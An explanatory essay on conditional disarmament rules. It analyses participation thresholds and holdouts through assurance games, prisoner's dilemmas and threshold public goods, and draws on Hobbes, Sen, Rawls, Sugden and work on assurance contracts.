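# Disarming only if others do: conditional cooperation, participation thresholds and holdouts

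## What a conditional disarmament rule is, and the games that describe it

Under a conditional disarmament rule, each party gives up a weapon, or some other advantage over its rivals, if enough of the others do the same. The parties are usually states, but neighbors who own guns or companies that sell a risky product could follow the same kind of rule. Its attraction is that no party has to be disarmed among armed rivals. Its weakness is that it requires nothing of anyone until enough parties have disarmed, so ten states that all wait for the others can keep every one of their weapons and still comply fully.

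The usual tool for this question is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied either-or choices such as whether to wear a helmet, carry a gun or ratify a nuclear treaty. He opened with an ice hockey player who had told Newsweek that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that states have no equivalent of the league. He argues that without an international sovereign to make and enforce laws, a cooperative policy that works well if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not.

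### Three senses of "binds"

A rule can bind a state by interest, by duty or by law. It binds by interest if complying is the state's best choice given what the others are doing, by duty if the state ought to comply whether or not complying is in its interest, and by law if the state has accepted the rule and the rule is in force.

One of these senses can apply without the others, though they are easily confused. A treaty may be in force for ten governments, each of which would gain by cheating. A government that has signed nothing may find that its arsenal is no longer worth keeping once most of its rivals have disarmed. And a state that promised to match its rivals may owe it to them to disarm before any treaty takes effect, even if doing so leaves it somewhat worse off.

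Schelling observed that some improved arrangements enforce themselves once everyone confidently expects them, while others need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's. A conditional disarmament rule is meant to provide the last of these. Whether it can work without coercion or an enforceable contract depends on the payoffs.

### Three thresholds

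"Enough" can also mean three different things. The provision threshold is the number of participants at which the shared benefit, such as a lower risk of war, actually appears. The personal threshold is the number of others who must comply before a given party prefers to comply. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), builds its models on this personal threshold, the point at which net benefits begin to exceed net costs for that particular actor. The stated threshold is the number that drafters write into a rule or treaty as the point at which it takes effect.

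Suppose that a region of ten states becomes safe once seven have disarmed. A government with hostile neighbors might still wait for nine others, and the drafters of a treaty might have settled on five ratifications. Five states would then be under a legal obligation to disarm in a region that was not yet safe, and the nervous government would still be holding on to its weapons. (There is also a trap in the counting. A provision threshold includes everyone who takes part, while a personal threshold includes only the others, so the seventh participant looks out at six.)

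Personal thresholds can differ, and small differences can greatly change the outcome. Granovetter uses the distribution of thresholds in a population to calculate how many people end up acting. Suppose ten states have thresholds from 0 to 9, with one state at each number. The state with threshold 0 disarms unprompted, then the state with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all ten have disarmed. If the state with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first state would disarm, even though the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6.

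The provision threshold may not be a fixed count either. In Schelling's lighthouse example, shipowners need only enough contributors to share the cost, however many others use the light for free. In his whaling example, whalers who limit their catch also depend on how many others don't, because if enough ships hunt without limit, the restrained whalers won't benefit from their restraint, however many there are. Disarmament is probably more like whaling. A treaty that needs seven ratifications would take effect among ten states or among thirty, but the seven disarmed states would face three holdouts in the first case and twenty-three in the second.

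### Version A: an assurance game

The table shows how the payoffs matter in an example with ten identical states, each of which either disarms or keeps its arms. It gives one state's payoff, in arbitrary units, under three assumptions, and *m* is the number of the other nine states that disarm. Each cell lists the payoff for disarming first and the payoff for keeping arms second.

| Others that disarm (*m*) | Version A | Version B | Version C |
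|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 6.5 | 0 or 2 | −2 or 0 |
| 5 | 5 or 6.5 | 5 or 7 | −2 or 0 |
| 6 | 6 or 6.5 | 6 or 8 | 8 or 0 |
| 7 | 7 or 6.5 | 7 or 9 | 8 or 10 |
| 9 | 9 or 6.5 | 9 or 11 | 8 or 10 |

In version A, a state that disarms gets *m*, the number of other states that have disarmed, and a state that stays armed gets 6.5 whatever the others do. If six others have disarmed, it does better to stay armed, because disarming would give it only 6. If seven have, disarming gives it 7, so its personal threshold is seven.

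Two outcomes are stable. If all ten states disarm, each gets 9, and a state that rearmed alone would drop to 6.5. If none disarm, each gets 6.5, and a state that disarmed alone would drop to 0. Both are Nash equilibria ("equilibria" from here on), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains as outcomes in which nobody could have gained by changing their own move alone. In every other outcome, at least one state would gain by switching. If exactly seven states disarm, for example, each of the seven sees only six others disarmed and would rather rearm, while the three outsiders see seven disarmed and would rather disarm.

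Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Jervis applies the story to arms. Each state ranks joint disarmament first, being armed while others are disarmed second, an arms race third, and being disarmed while others are armed last. The obstacle to cooperation is doubt. A hunter may fear that another does not understand the plan, cannot resist a passing rabbit, or distrusts some third hunter, and voicing these doubts makes everyone more likely to leave. How risky each equilibrium looks then affects which one the group ends up in, and game theorists call this comparison of risks risk dominance.

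A rule of "disarm if at least seven others do" fits this game exactly, since it prescribes what each state would choose anyway. But states also follow the rule if they all stay armed, so it does nothing to get the first seven to disarm.

The flat payoff of 6.5 for keeping arms is a simplification, because in Jervis's ranking an armed state does better when its rivals are disarmed than when they are armed. If keeping arms instead yields 3.25 plus half of *m*, the personal threshold is still seven, and "all disarm" and "none disarm" are still the two equilibria, now worth 9 and 3.25 to each state. But a smaller group can now gain by disarming together. Five states that do so get 4 each, more than the 3.25 they would get if every state were armed. Yet any one of them would get 5.25 by rearming, and each outsider gets 5.75 by staying armed but would get only 5 by disarming. Schelling described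 this case, in which a coalition is large enough to be worth having but too small to bring in the rest. If the shared benefit means doing better than when all states are armed, its provision threshold is five participants, while the personal threshold is seven others.

With the same payoffs, a few holdouts (parties that stay out while others comply) can remove each remaining state's individual incentive to disarm. Suppose three of the ten states refuse to disarm under any circumstances. Each of the other seven then has at most six disarmed states around it, so it does better with arms at every possible *m*, although all seven would rather have 6 apiece than 3.25. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) contains a general version of this result. If enough players in a stag hunt always defect, the others can't reach the tipping point and are left in a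 dilemma, but having enough players who always cooperate gets the others past it.

### Version B: a prisoner's dilemma

In version B, a state that disarms still gets *m*, but one that keeps its arms gets *m* + 2. Because keeping arms is better by 2 however many others disarm, no state has a personal threshold, and the only equilibrium is for all ten to stay armed and get 2 each. All of them would prefer joint disarmament, which would give each state 9, but a single holdout among nine disarmed states would get 11.

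This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers first tested the payoffs in early 1950 by having two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Oye explains that players rank joint cooperation first in the stag hunt but second in the prisoner's dilemma, behind defecting while the other side cooperates.

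When there are many players, Schelling uses *k* for the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if nobody else does. In version B, *k* is four. If four states disarm, they get 3 each instead of 2, while the six holdouts get 6 each. The four still have reason to resent the holdouts, and each of them could get 5 by rearming.

In version B, whatever number of others the rule requires, a state that sees that number disarm gets 2 more by breaking the rule than by complying. If the number is seven, for example, it gets 7 by complying and 9 by breaking the rule. In a single play, a conditional rule alone therefore never gives a state a self-interested reason to disarm, though it may bind as a duty or in law. A penalty of more than 2 on each holdout would make complying the better choice. Repetition can also help, because a state that expects to deal with the same rivals again has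 to weigh today's gain against the cooperation it may lose later. Oye points out that this works only if states can tell reliably who has defected, and that governments may be unable to detect each other's violations of arms control agreements.

Inspection may even determine which game the states are in. In a footnote, Schelling supposes that a person prefers to carry a weapon if everyone else does but not if everyone else is unarmed, and asks whether the same could be true of nations and nuclear weapons. These preferences match version A, but if the weapons are hidden, nobody knows how many others have disarmed. Schelling also thought that visibility would probably change the payoffs, because the risks of being armed depend on whether others can see the weapons, and that the result might be a prisoner's dilemma. He noted that reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody can prohibit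 the weapons.

### Version C: a threshold public good

Sometimes the whole benefit arrives once enough states disarm. In version C, each state that contributes by disarming loses 2, and if at least seven of the ten do so, every state gains 10, armed or not. Economists call this a threshold public good. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, gave the standard analysis of the case where each person either makes a fixed contribution or makes none.

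If five or fewer others contribute, a state that joins loses 2, because the total still falls short of seven. If exactly six others contribute, the state gets 8 by joining and 0 by staying out. The state is then pivotal, meaning that its own choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold. If seven others contribute, the state gets 10 by staying out and only 8 by joining.

That last comparison shows why an eighth contributor is tempted to keep its arms. The other seven already secure the benefit, so it saves 2 by not disarming. If eight states have already contributed, none of them is pivotal and all eight have the same reason to leave. One can leave without ending the benefit, but if two leave at once, only six remain, everybody loses the 10, and each of the six still bears the loss of 2 from disarming.

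In equilibrium, either nobody contributes or exactly seven players do, and there are 120 different groups of seven. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium, with or without a refund for those who contribute to a failed effort. McBride (2003) restates this result and adds that inefficient equilibria can also exist. The efficient outcome is therefore stable once reached, but the players still have to settle who contributes. This is difficult even with two players. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes an experiment in which two participants have 56 items each and must correctly recycle 84 between them for the group to benefit, so neither can reach the target alone. Every division that adds up to exactly 84 is an equilibrium, whether they recycle 42 each or one recycles all 56 and the other 28.

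Version C also doesn't fit the simple idea of a personal threshold. In version A, a state that is willing to disarm when seven others have is still willing when eight or nine have. In version C, a state wants to disarm only when exactly six others do, so a rule of "disarm if at least six others do" would require the eighth, ninth and tenth states to act against their interest. States are tempted to hold out even if extra contributions do some good. In the model of *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), any surplus over the threshold improves the public good, but once enough contributions are secure, the players who have yet to choose are in a prisoner's dilemma.

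Differences between states can undo even the efficient equilibrium. In *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, Chen, Tao and Yu (2021) let players hold unequal endowments and receive a share of the total if the project succeeds. In one of their examples, four players hold 2, 2, 2 and 9, and the project needs 10. It cannot succeed without the large player, but that player would get back only half of what the group puts in, which is at most 7.5, so it keeps its 9. An arms treaty that cannot work without the state with the biggest arsenal could fail for the same reason. Chen and colleagues also proved that deciding whether such a group has any successful equilibrium is NP-complete, meaning no known method does it quickly for every large group.

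### Which game, and five views of the rule

The security dilemma underlies all three versions. Jervis defines it as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large threatened any other state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

Changes in weapons or beliefs can move states from one game to another. Oye credits Jervis with showing how a prisoner's dilemma may turn into a stag hunt if the gains from joint cooperation rise relative to the gains from exploiting others. He also cites Harrison Wagner's warning that these games often do not fit international politics. If at least one side prefers an arms race to arms control, there is no shared benefit to provide, and no number of disarmed rivals will persuade that side to disarm. If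 no side gains by defecting, states will disarm without a rule, so a conditional disarmament rule can matter only in the cases between these two.

There are five views about what makes the rule binding. The first is that willingness to match others is enough, an idea that goes back to Thomas Hobbes and that Amartya Sen connected with the assurance game. The second is that someone must state the required number of participants in advance, because otherwise no state can tell when it should disarm. The third, contrary to the second, is that the number can stay open because states can watch one another and adjust as they go. The fourth is that setting a number achieves little unless holdouts are penalized for staying armed. The fifth is that some state must disarm before the condition is met, or it never will be.

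## The view that a willingness to match others is enough

On this view, a conditional disarmament rule needs no ruler to enforce it. If every party would rather disarm along with its neighbors than stay armed while they disarm, and each trusts the others to feel the same way, all will disarm and none will want to rearm. The idea goes back to Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes set out to prove that people need an absolute sovereign, but the moral rules he laid down in the book ask people to do little more than match one another.

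### Hobbes's second law

Hobbes imagines people living with no government over them, a condition now known as the state of nature. Everyone there has a right to do anything they judge necessary to stay alive, even to other people's bodies, and the result is a war of all against all. He counts as war any period in which people are known to be willing to fight, whether or not they are fighting. By that standard kings are always at war, since they keep guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbors' countries. (He thought this did their subjects less harm than anarchy would, because armed kings at least protect industry at home.)

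Hobbes's first law of nature is that people should seek peace as far as they have any hope of getting it, and otherwise use every advantage of war. Under the second law, a person should be willing, "when others are so too", to lay down the right to all things, as far as he thinks this necessary for peace and his own defense, and be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. In *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, Piirimäe (2006) says that an agreement to lay down this right is most plausibly interpreted as mutual disarmament.

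Hobbes's law requires a person to be willing to lay down his right, and someone in the state of nature can be willing while still carrying a sword. The condition is that others be willing too, not that they have already acted. If everyone had to wait until the others had acted, nobody could begin, but ten willing people already satisfy the condition for one another. However, they can't directly observe one another's willingness. Hobbes adds that if others will not lay down their right, nobody has a reason to lay down his own, since he would only be exposing himself as prey.

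The words about necessity let each person judge how much to give up. But Hobbes held that nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker, so a state that followed the second law could keep whatever it needed to repel an invasion. Under the final clause, a government that wants to keep 200 warheads must be content for each of its neighbors to keep 200 as well.

### Conscience and action

In Chapter 15, Hobbes adds that the laws of nature bind in two ways. They always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, which means that a person must want them to take effect. They bind *in foro externo*, in outward action, only some of the time, because someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would bring about his own ruin. But Hobbes is just as firm that a person who has "sufficient security" that others will observe the laws, and still does not observe them himself, is seeking war.

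The duty in conscience partly repairs the main weakness of a conditional rule, which is that ten states can all comply with it by waiting for one another. Hobbes requires an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" to bring the laws into effect. He adds that someone whose actions conform to a law can still break it in conscience if his purpose was against it. On this account, a government that promises to disarm once its rivals do, while hoping that they never will, would be in breach, though its rivals would have a hard time proving it.

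What kind of "ought" this is is less clear. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, points out that Hobbes defines the laws of nature as conclusions about what helps to preserve us, so someone who breaks one is first of all being imprudent. Bertram (2008), in *Puzzling about Hobbes and obligation*, considers an anarchy where everyone else obeys these laws. You would apparently have to obey them too, although you had agreed to nothing, yet Hobbes says elsewhere that every obligation arises from some act of one's own. Bertram tentatively proposes that people have both general duties, such as seeking peace, and particular duties that they take on by agreement. The dangers of the state of nature excuse them from acting on the general duties.

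Several readers replied to Bertram that Hobbes would not have believed in such an anarchy, because someone would soon take advantage of it. Bertram was unhappy with that answer because it bases a claim about obligation on a claim about human psychology. But psychology matters a great deal for disarmament, since whether a peaceful group can last without a ruler depends on whether its members want to cheat once they feel safe.

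### Why the choice of game matters

Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, usually by arguing over which game Hobbes was describing. David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) treated the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma that people play once. Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton, writing in the 1980s, thought that people in it play the prisoner's dilemma over and over. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, rejects both readings, relying in particular on the difference between the second law and the third, which tells people to keep the covenants they have made. (A covenant is an agreement in which at least one side is trusted to do its part later.)

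Moehler's payoffs illustrate the disagreement. Each of two people gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Someone who cooperates alone gets −2, and someone who defects alone gets 3. If *p* is the probability that the other person will cooperate, cooperating has an expected payoff of 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and defecting has one of 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, so anyone who thinks the probability is higher than that should cooperate.

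If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 3 to 6, the value Moehler assigns to a free rider who escapes detection, defecting is better by exactly 2 whatever *p* is, and no amount of trust will help. Lecture notes on Hobbes from Pomona College adopt the prisoner's dilemma reading and apply it to a non-aggression pact. After two people make the pact, each must decide every day whether to keep it, and their incentives are the same as before. According to the notes, only a state can get them out of the war.

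In Version A, the assurance game among ten states from the previous section, however, a state that expects all nine others to disarm would lose 2.5 by keeping its arms. It therefore has nothing to gain from a secret stockpile, and no threat is needed to stop it from cheating. Even if it is uncertain about the others, but thinks each is equally likely to disarm, it should disarm once that probability passes about 72 percent, because disarming is then worth more on average than the 6.5 it gets by staying armed.

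Hampton argued instead that people in the state of nature fail to cooperate because they are too short-sighted to see that cooperation would benefit them in the long run. Moehler accepts that some people may make this mistake. But he argues that even farsighted people who believed everyone else was farsighted would hold back, because they would lack assurance about what the others would do. The remedy on Hampton's view is to teach people about their long-term interests, while on Moehler's it is to give them grounds for confidence in one another.

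### Where the assurance reading is weakest

The assurance reading depends on the claim that mutual peace is better for each party than being the only one armed. Piirimäe finds support for it in Hobbes's reply to a skeptic he calls the Foole, where Hobbes argues that someone who breaks faith with those who help him cannot expect to keep the allies he needs to survive. If that is the only reason peace is better than a successful betrayal, the ranking depends on others finding out about the betrayal. Kiesselbach makes a related criticism, that Hobbes's appeal to prudence works only where people can publicly identify contract-breakers. A state that could hide its missiles well enough might therefore face a prisoner's dilemma again.

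The ranking can also reverse if the parties care about being ahead. Piirimäe starts with an assurance game in which mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each player, defecting alone 3, mutual defection 2 and cooperating alone 1. He then supposes that each player gives some weight to the gap between the two payoffs, as Hobbes's glory-seekers would. If the gap and a player's own payoff each count for half, cooperating together is worth 2 and defecting alone is worth 2.5, so the players are now in a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, any weight on the gap above one third has this effect, and with a second set, which Piirimäe thinks closer to Hobbes, one seventh is enough. He concedes that the numbers are conjectural. Still, the result is awkward for anyone applying this view to military rivals, who often want weapons in order to stay ahead.

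People may also differ in their willingness to match others. Graham Dodds and David Shoemaker, in *Why We Can't All Just Get Along* (2002), point out that Hobbes describes two kinds of people, "moderates" who play as if in an assurance game and "dominators" who play as if in a prisoner's dilemma. Eggers, in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, agrees that one game cannot cover everyone, and adds that people also compete for things they cannot share, where there is no cooperative outcome. In version A, the moderates could stay disarmed alongside two dominators who never disarmed, since each of the eight moderates would still see seven other disarmed states. With three dominators, each moderate would see only six, which is too few.

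So a willingness to match others is enough for parties that value safety above advantage, as long as few of the others have different priorities. This restriction is substantial but useful, because it shows which facts about the parties would have to be true for the view to hold.

### Rousseau, Sen and Rawls

Rousseau's stag hunt shows that the right payoffs do not guarantee cooperation. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) notes that Rousseau's hunters have no scruples about leaving to chase a rabbit, care very little about the companions who go hungry as a result, and do not plan even for the next day. They fail even though no hunter gains by spoiling a hunt that would have succeeded. Willingness to match others therefore has to include enough foresight to recognize that matching is in one's own interest.

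*Assuring Cooperation* also contains what is probably the best argument for this view. Suppose a group stuck in a prisoner's dilemma appoints a ruler to punish defectors. Each member should fear the ruler only if enough others do, because a ruler whom nobody obeys cannot punish anyone. The members are now in an assurance game about whether to obey. The same holds for legal officials, who need to know that other officials will treat the same rules as binding. If this is right, people need confidence in one another with or without a ruler, and the ruler cannot be the only source of that confidence.

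The economist Amartya Sen separated the two problems in a 1967 paper about how much a society should save for later generations. His isolation problem is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In his assurance problem, each person prefers to contribute if everyone else does. Sen argued that people in the isolation problem need an enforced agreement, while people in the assurance problem need only be confident that the others will contribute. Version A requires slightly less than Sen's assurance problem, since seven of the other nine are enough.

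John Rawls took up both problems in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and still saw a need for rulers. He thought that even citizens who share a sense of justice may suspect one another of not doing their part, and that this suspicion can make them stop doing theirs. Public penalties remove the grounds for suspicion, even if the government hardly ever has to impose them. Moehler also keeps the sovereign, and wants it to punish anyone who defects once society exists. Someone who holds that mutual confidence can do without a ruler has to add that penalties are only one source of confidence, and that inspections or a long record of good conduct could take their place. This seems plausible for ten governments that can watch each other's missile sites, but less plausible for the millions of strangers Rawls was writing about.

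### A duty to do what others are doing

The argument so far has been about interest, but in 1984 another economist, Robert Sugden, proposed a principle of reciprocity that makes matching a duty. If all the other members of a group you belong to are making at least a certain effort toward a shared benefit, and you would want everyone in the group, including yourself, to make at least that much effort, then you owe it to the others to do so. You have no such duty if they are not making that effort.

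The principle adds the most in version B, the prisoner's dilemma. If the nine other states have disarmed, the tenth would still gain 2 by staying armed. But it prefers a world in which all ten disarm to one in which none do, so it has a duty to disarm.

Because the principle applies to any group, a holdout does not release everyone else from the duty to disarm. In version B, the smallest group that gains by disarming on its own has four states. If three states have disarmed, a fourth owes it to them to join, even though six others stay armed. If only two have disarmed, a third has no such duty, because a group of three would gain nothing.

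In version C, the threshold public good, seven disarmed states secure the whole benefit. Sugden's principle would still require an eighth state to disarm, because that state would rather all eight disarmed than none did, even though its sacrifice would add nothing. Some people will think this fair and others wasteful. If nobody has disarmed, the principle requires nothing of anyone, so it can keep a group disarmed but gives no state a duty to disarm first.

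### The objection that nobody can safely go first

Hobbes himself makes the strongest objection to this view. He argues that if two people in the state of nature agree that both will do their parts later, their covenant is void "upon any reasonable suspicion". Without the fear of some coercive power, words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger, so whoever acts first has no assurance that the other will follow and exposes himself to his enemy.

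Defenders can reply that this passage describes a lack of trust and does not show that cheating is advantageous. Hobbes thinks that once one side has performed, the other is obliged to do so too, even without a sovereign. For example, a prisoner of war who promises a ransom and is released on trust must pay it, though he and his captors share no ruler. Corsa (2011), in *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool*, explains this obligation on Hobbes's principles. A law that binds in conscience also binds in action unless a person honestly believes that acting on it would endanger his life, and he cannot honestly believe this once the other party has performed.

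Gauthier went further in 1988, when he no longer thought the state of nature was a true prisoner's dilemma. He argued that if it is rational to perform second, it is rational to perform first, because the first performance brings about the second. Piirimäe objects that Hobbes never says this, and that if it were true the state of nature would not be a state of war. The inference also assumes that the second party is rational, which the first party cannot count on. In Hampton's example of a bargain between individuals, a horse is exchanged for a cow, so a party who makes a mistake loses one animal, but a party who makes a mistake about disarmament could lose much more.

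Hobbes limits when fear can void a covenant. The fear must arise from something new, such as a fresh sign that the other side will not perform, because a fear that did not stop someone from promising should not stop him from performing. A government that signed a treaty knowing that its rivals were untrustworthy could not later cite their general untrustworthiness as its reason for staying armed. Yet in chapter 15 he says that covenants become valid only when there is a power strong enough to compel people to keep them. The Pomona notes seem right to call him "wobbly" on the point.

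The reply covers less with ten states than with two. A released prisoner deals with a single captor who has already done his part, but in version A a state that sees one rival disarm still faces eight armed ones. It has no reason to follow until seven others have disarmed. The reply explains why the eighth, ninth and tenth states would join and why no state would leave afterwards. But the first seven would still have to take the risk that Hobbes warned against, unless they could all disarm at the same moment.

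Hobbes doesn't specify in his second law how many others must be willing. He says elsewhere that no fixed number of allies is enough for security, because the number needed depends on the strength of the enemy people fear. A state willing to match others would have to decide for itself when enough of them had disarmed, and its neighbors might arrive at a different number.

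## The view that the required number should be stated in advance

Hobbes's second law does not specify how many others must be willing to disarm, and the obvious remedy is to state a number. If a treaty takes effect once seven states have signed it, every government knows how many signatures it is waiting for. Stating the number can also give some governments a new reason to sign.

### How a number changes the choice

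In version B, the prisoner's dilemma among ten states, a state gains 2 by keeping its arms however many others disarm. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if at least seven states sign it. If it takes effect, the signatories disarm; otherwise, all ten states stay armed. When exactly six others have signed, a state gets 6 by signing, because those six will disarm along with it. If it refuses, the treaty fails and it gets 2. Without the treaty, if six others disarmed, the state would get 6 by disarming and 8 by staying armed. The treaty makes the state pivotal, so it can no longer stay armed while those six disarm.

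A state that sees seven others have signed gets a payoff of 7 by signing and 9 by staying out, because the treaty will take effect without it. Stating the number has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like version C, the threshold public good, in which a state loses 2 by disarming and every state gains 10 if at least seven disarm.

The table shows what a state in version C gains by disarming instead of staying armed. In the last two columns, the benefit requires all ten states to disarm. A refund means a state bears the burden of disarming only if the effort succeeds.

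| Others that disarm | Seven needed | Seven needed, with refund | Ten needed | Ten needed, with refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 or 8 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 9 | −2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |

If seven states must disarm to produce the benefit, an eighth is still tempted to stay armed. If all ten must disarm, no state can free-ride, because the tenth gets 8 by joining and 0 by refusing. But then a single refusal deprives everyone of the benefit and, without a refund, the other nine lose 2 each.

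### When nobody knows who the seven will be

The number seven doesn't tell any particular state whether it should be one of the seven. Suppose that the ten states decide at the same moment and that each disarms with the same probability, *p*. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, use a condition that goes back to Palfrey and Rosenthal: in such an equilibrium, the probability of being pivotal must equal the cost of contributing divided by the benefit. In version C that ratio is 2/10. A state is pivotal if exactly six of the other nine disarm, and there are 84 ways to choose those six, so the condition is

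84*p*⁶(1 − *p*)³ = 0.2.

The equation has two solutions, *p* ≈ 0.54 and *p* ≈ 0.78, where *p* is the probability that each of the other states disarms. If *p* is below 0.54, a state should expect the effort to fail and keep its arms. Between the two values, it does better by disarming. Above 0.78, it should keep its arms because the others will probably manage without it. Nöldeke and Peña note that the upper equilibrium is stable and the lower one is not, so states that start with *p* a little below 0.54 will tend to drift toward the remaining equilibrium, where nobody disarms.

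Even the better equilibrium is wasteful. When each state disarms with 78 percent probability, at least seven disarm about 84 percent of the time and the average payoff is about 6.9, whereas a group that had agreed on its seven members would get at least 8 each. Requiring all ten states would demand more confidence, since each would take the risk only if every other state was at least 84 percent likely to disarm.

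Nöldeke and Peña also proved that if the number needed stays the same, the chance of success in the better equilibrium falls as the group grows. With the costs and benefits of version C and seven states still needed, a group of seventeen can sustain such an equilibrium. In a group of eighteen, a state's probability of being pivotal never reaches 0.2, and the only equilibrium in which all states behave alike is for nobody to disarm. Any seven of the eighteen could still succeed if everyone knew which seven they were. So a treaty may need to name its members as well as state the number required.

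### What a refund removes and what it leaves

A state can't get its scrapped missiles back. But a treaty that requires nobody to disarm until seven states have signed works like a refund, because a state loses almost nothing by signing a treaty that fails. Real arms treaties contain clauses of this kind. The clause removes the loss of 2 that a state would otherwise suffer if too few others joined, but a state is still tempted to stay armed if seven others disarm.

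Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that every mixed equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which more players contribute on average. In version C, the probability of signing rises only from about 78 to 80 percent, and the chance of success from 84 to 87 percent. More usefully, the lower equilibrium disappears. If each of the others signs with any probability between zero and 80 percent, a state now does better by signing too, so moderate pessimism is no longer self-fulfilling. Complete pessimism still can be, because a state that is sure nobody else will sign gains nothing by signing.

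Combining a refund with a requirement that everyone join also removes the temptation to free-ride. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates this with townspeople who must build a dike before a flood. In its example, someone who works alone wastes 100, each person gets 900 if all work, and a shirker gets 950 if the others build the dike. If the mayor will start work only when enough people turn up, nobody wastes any effort, but shirkers still do better than workers. If the mayor will start only when everyone turns up, a shirker gets nothing.

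Yet nothing guarantees that they will all take part. Whenever at least two people refuse, none of them can rescue the dike by joining alone, so none has a reason to change. If ten states must all take part, there are 1,014 equilibria, only one of which succeeds. Tabarrok puts the number for 25 people at more than 33 million. His count includes the cases where exactly one person is missing, which are not equilibria because that person would gain by joining, but leaving them out barely changes the total. If agreeing takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, only two equilibria remain, one where everyone takes part and one where nobody does. A belief that others will stay away is enough to bring about the second.

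### Contributions of any size

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reached a more hopeful result by letting people choose how much to contribute. In their streetlight example, each person offers any amount, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost and returns the money if they don't. Suppose the light costs 1 and two people each value it at 0.6. Both could offer nothing, since neither would pay the whole cost alone. But neither should offer more than 0.6, because a smaller offer is never worse and sometimes better. Each can then see that the other won't exceed 0.6, and so that an offer below 0.4 can't buy the light. Both should therefore offer at least about 0.4, and in equilibrium the two offers add up to exactly 1.

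Bagnoli and Lipman proved this for any number of people whose valuations add up to more than the cost. In every equilibrium that survives this kind of reasoning, the group buys the light, the offers exactly cover the cost, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. States in Version C can't adjust their contributions in this way, because each must either disarm or not. If the ten states could instead scrap any part of their arsenals, and safety required them to give up 14 in total, each could give up 1.4 and end up with 8.6. No state's contribution would then be superfluous, as an eighth state's is in Version C. The states would still have to agree on the shares, since many other divisions would also be equilibria.

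The result depends on everyone knowing what the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption, although they show that small doubts do little harm. It also depends on a sharp threshold. In another of their examples, two people each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7, and one light costs 1 while two cost 2.3. Both lights are worth having. But if the offers cover both, at least one person is offering 1 or more, and can save 1 by cutting that offer and lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them. The simple procedure therefore fails, and Bagnoli and Lipman replace it with successive rounds, each collecting for one more light. Arms reductions that bring a little more safety with each cut would have the same problem. This is a good argument for stating a number even where there is no natural threshold, because a withdrawal that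 would otherwise do slight damage then ends the whole agreement.

### Paying the signatories if the agreement fails

Tabarrok's own proposal, the dominant assurance contract, deals with the fear that others will not sign. An organizer promises each signatory a payment if too few people sign. Suppose an outside sponsor offers the ten states a treaty that needs all ten signatures, and promises 1 to every signatory if it fails. A state that signs gets 8 if the other nine also sign and 1 if any of them refuses, while a state that refuses gets 0 in either case. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the others do, so all ten states sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

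With a requirement of seven, the same promise is less effective. It eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody signs, because any state could then collect the payment by signing. But a state that expects seven others to sign still prefers staying out, which gives it 10, to signing, which gives it 8. Tabarrok shows that exactly the required number sign in these equilibria and that there is one equilibrium for each possible set of signatories, so version C again has 120 equilibria.

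His results are weaker when people don't know how much others value the benefit. In an example where valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the public good costs nothing to produce, the contract that maximizes the organizer's profit succeeds only about half the time. A sponsor that wanted disarmament rather than profit could choose terms that made success more likely, but would have to be ready to pay out if the contract failed.

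### Treaties with a minimum number of members

Economists who study environmental treaties have found the same tension between signing and staying out. Jang, Patel and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Co-Financing Agreements and Reciprocity*, consider an agreement whose signatories share the cost of one another's investments. In their four-player example, each investment costs 10 and is worth 9 to every player, so nobody would invest alone. If two players sign and invest, each gets 18 and pays 10, which leaves 8. Either of them would get 0 by not signing, since the other would then not invest. A third player already gets 18 without paying and would get only 17 by signing. In equilibrium, therefore, either two players sign or none do, even though each of the four would get 26 if everyone invested.

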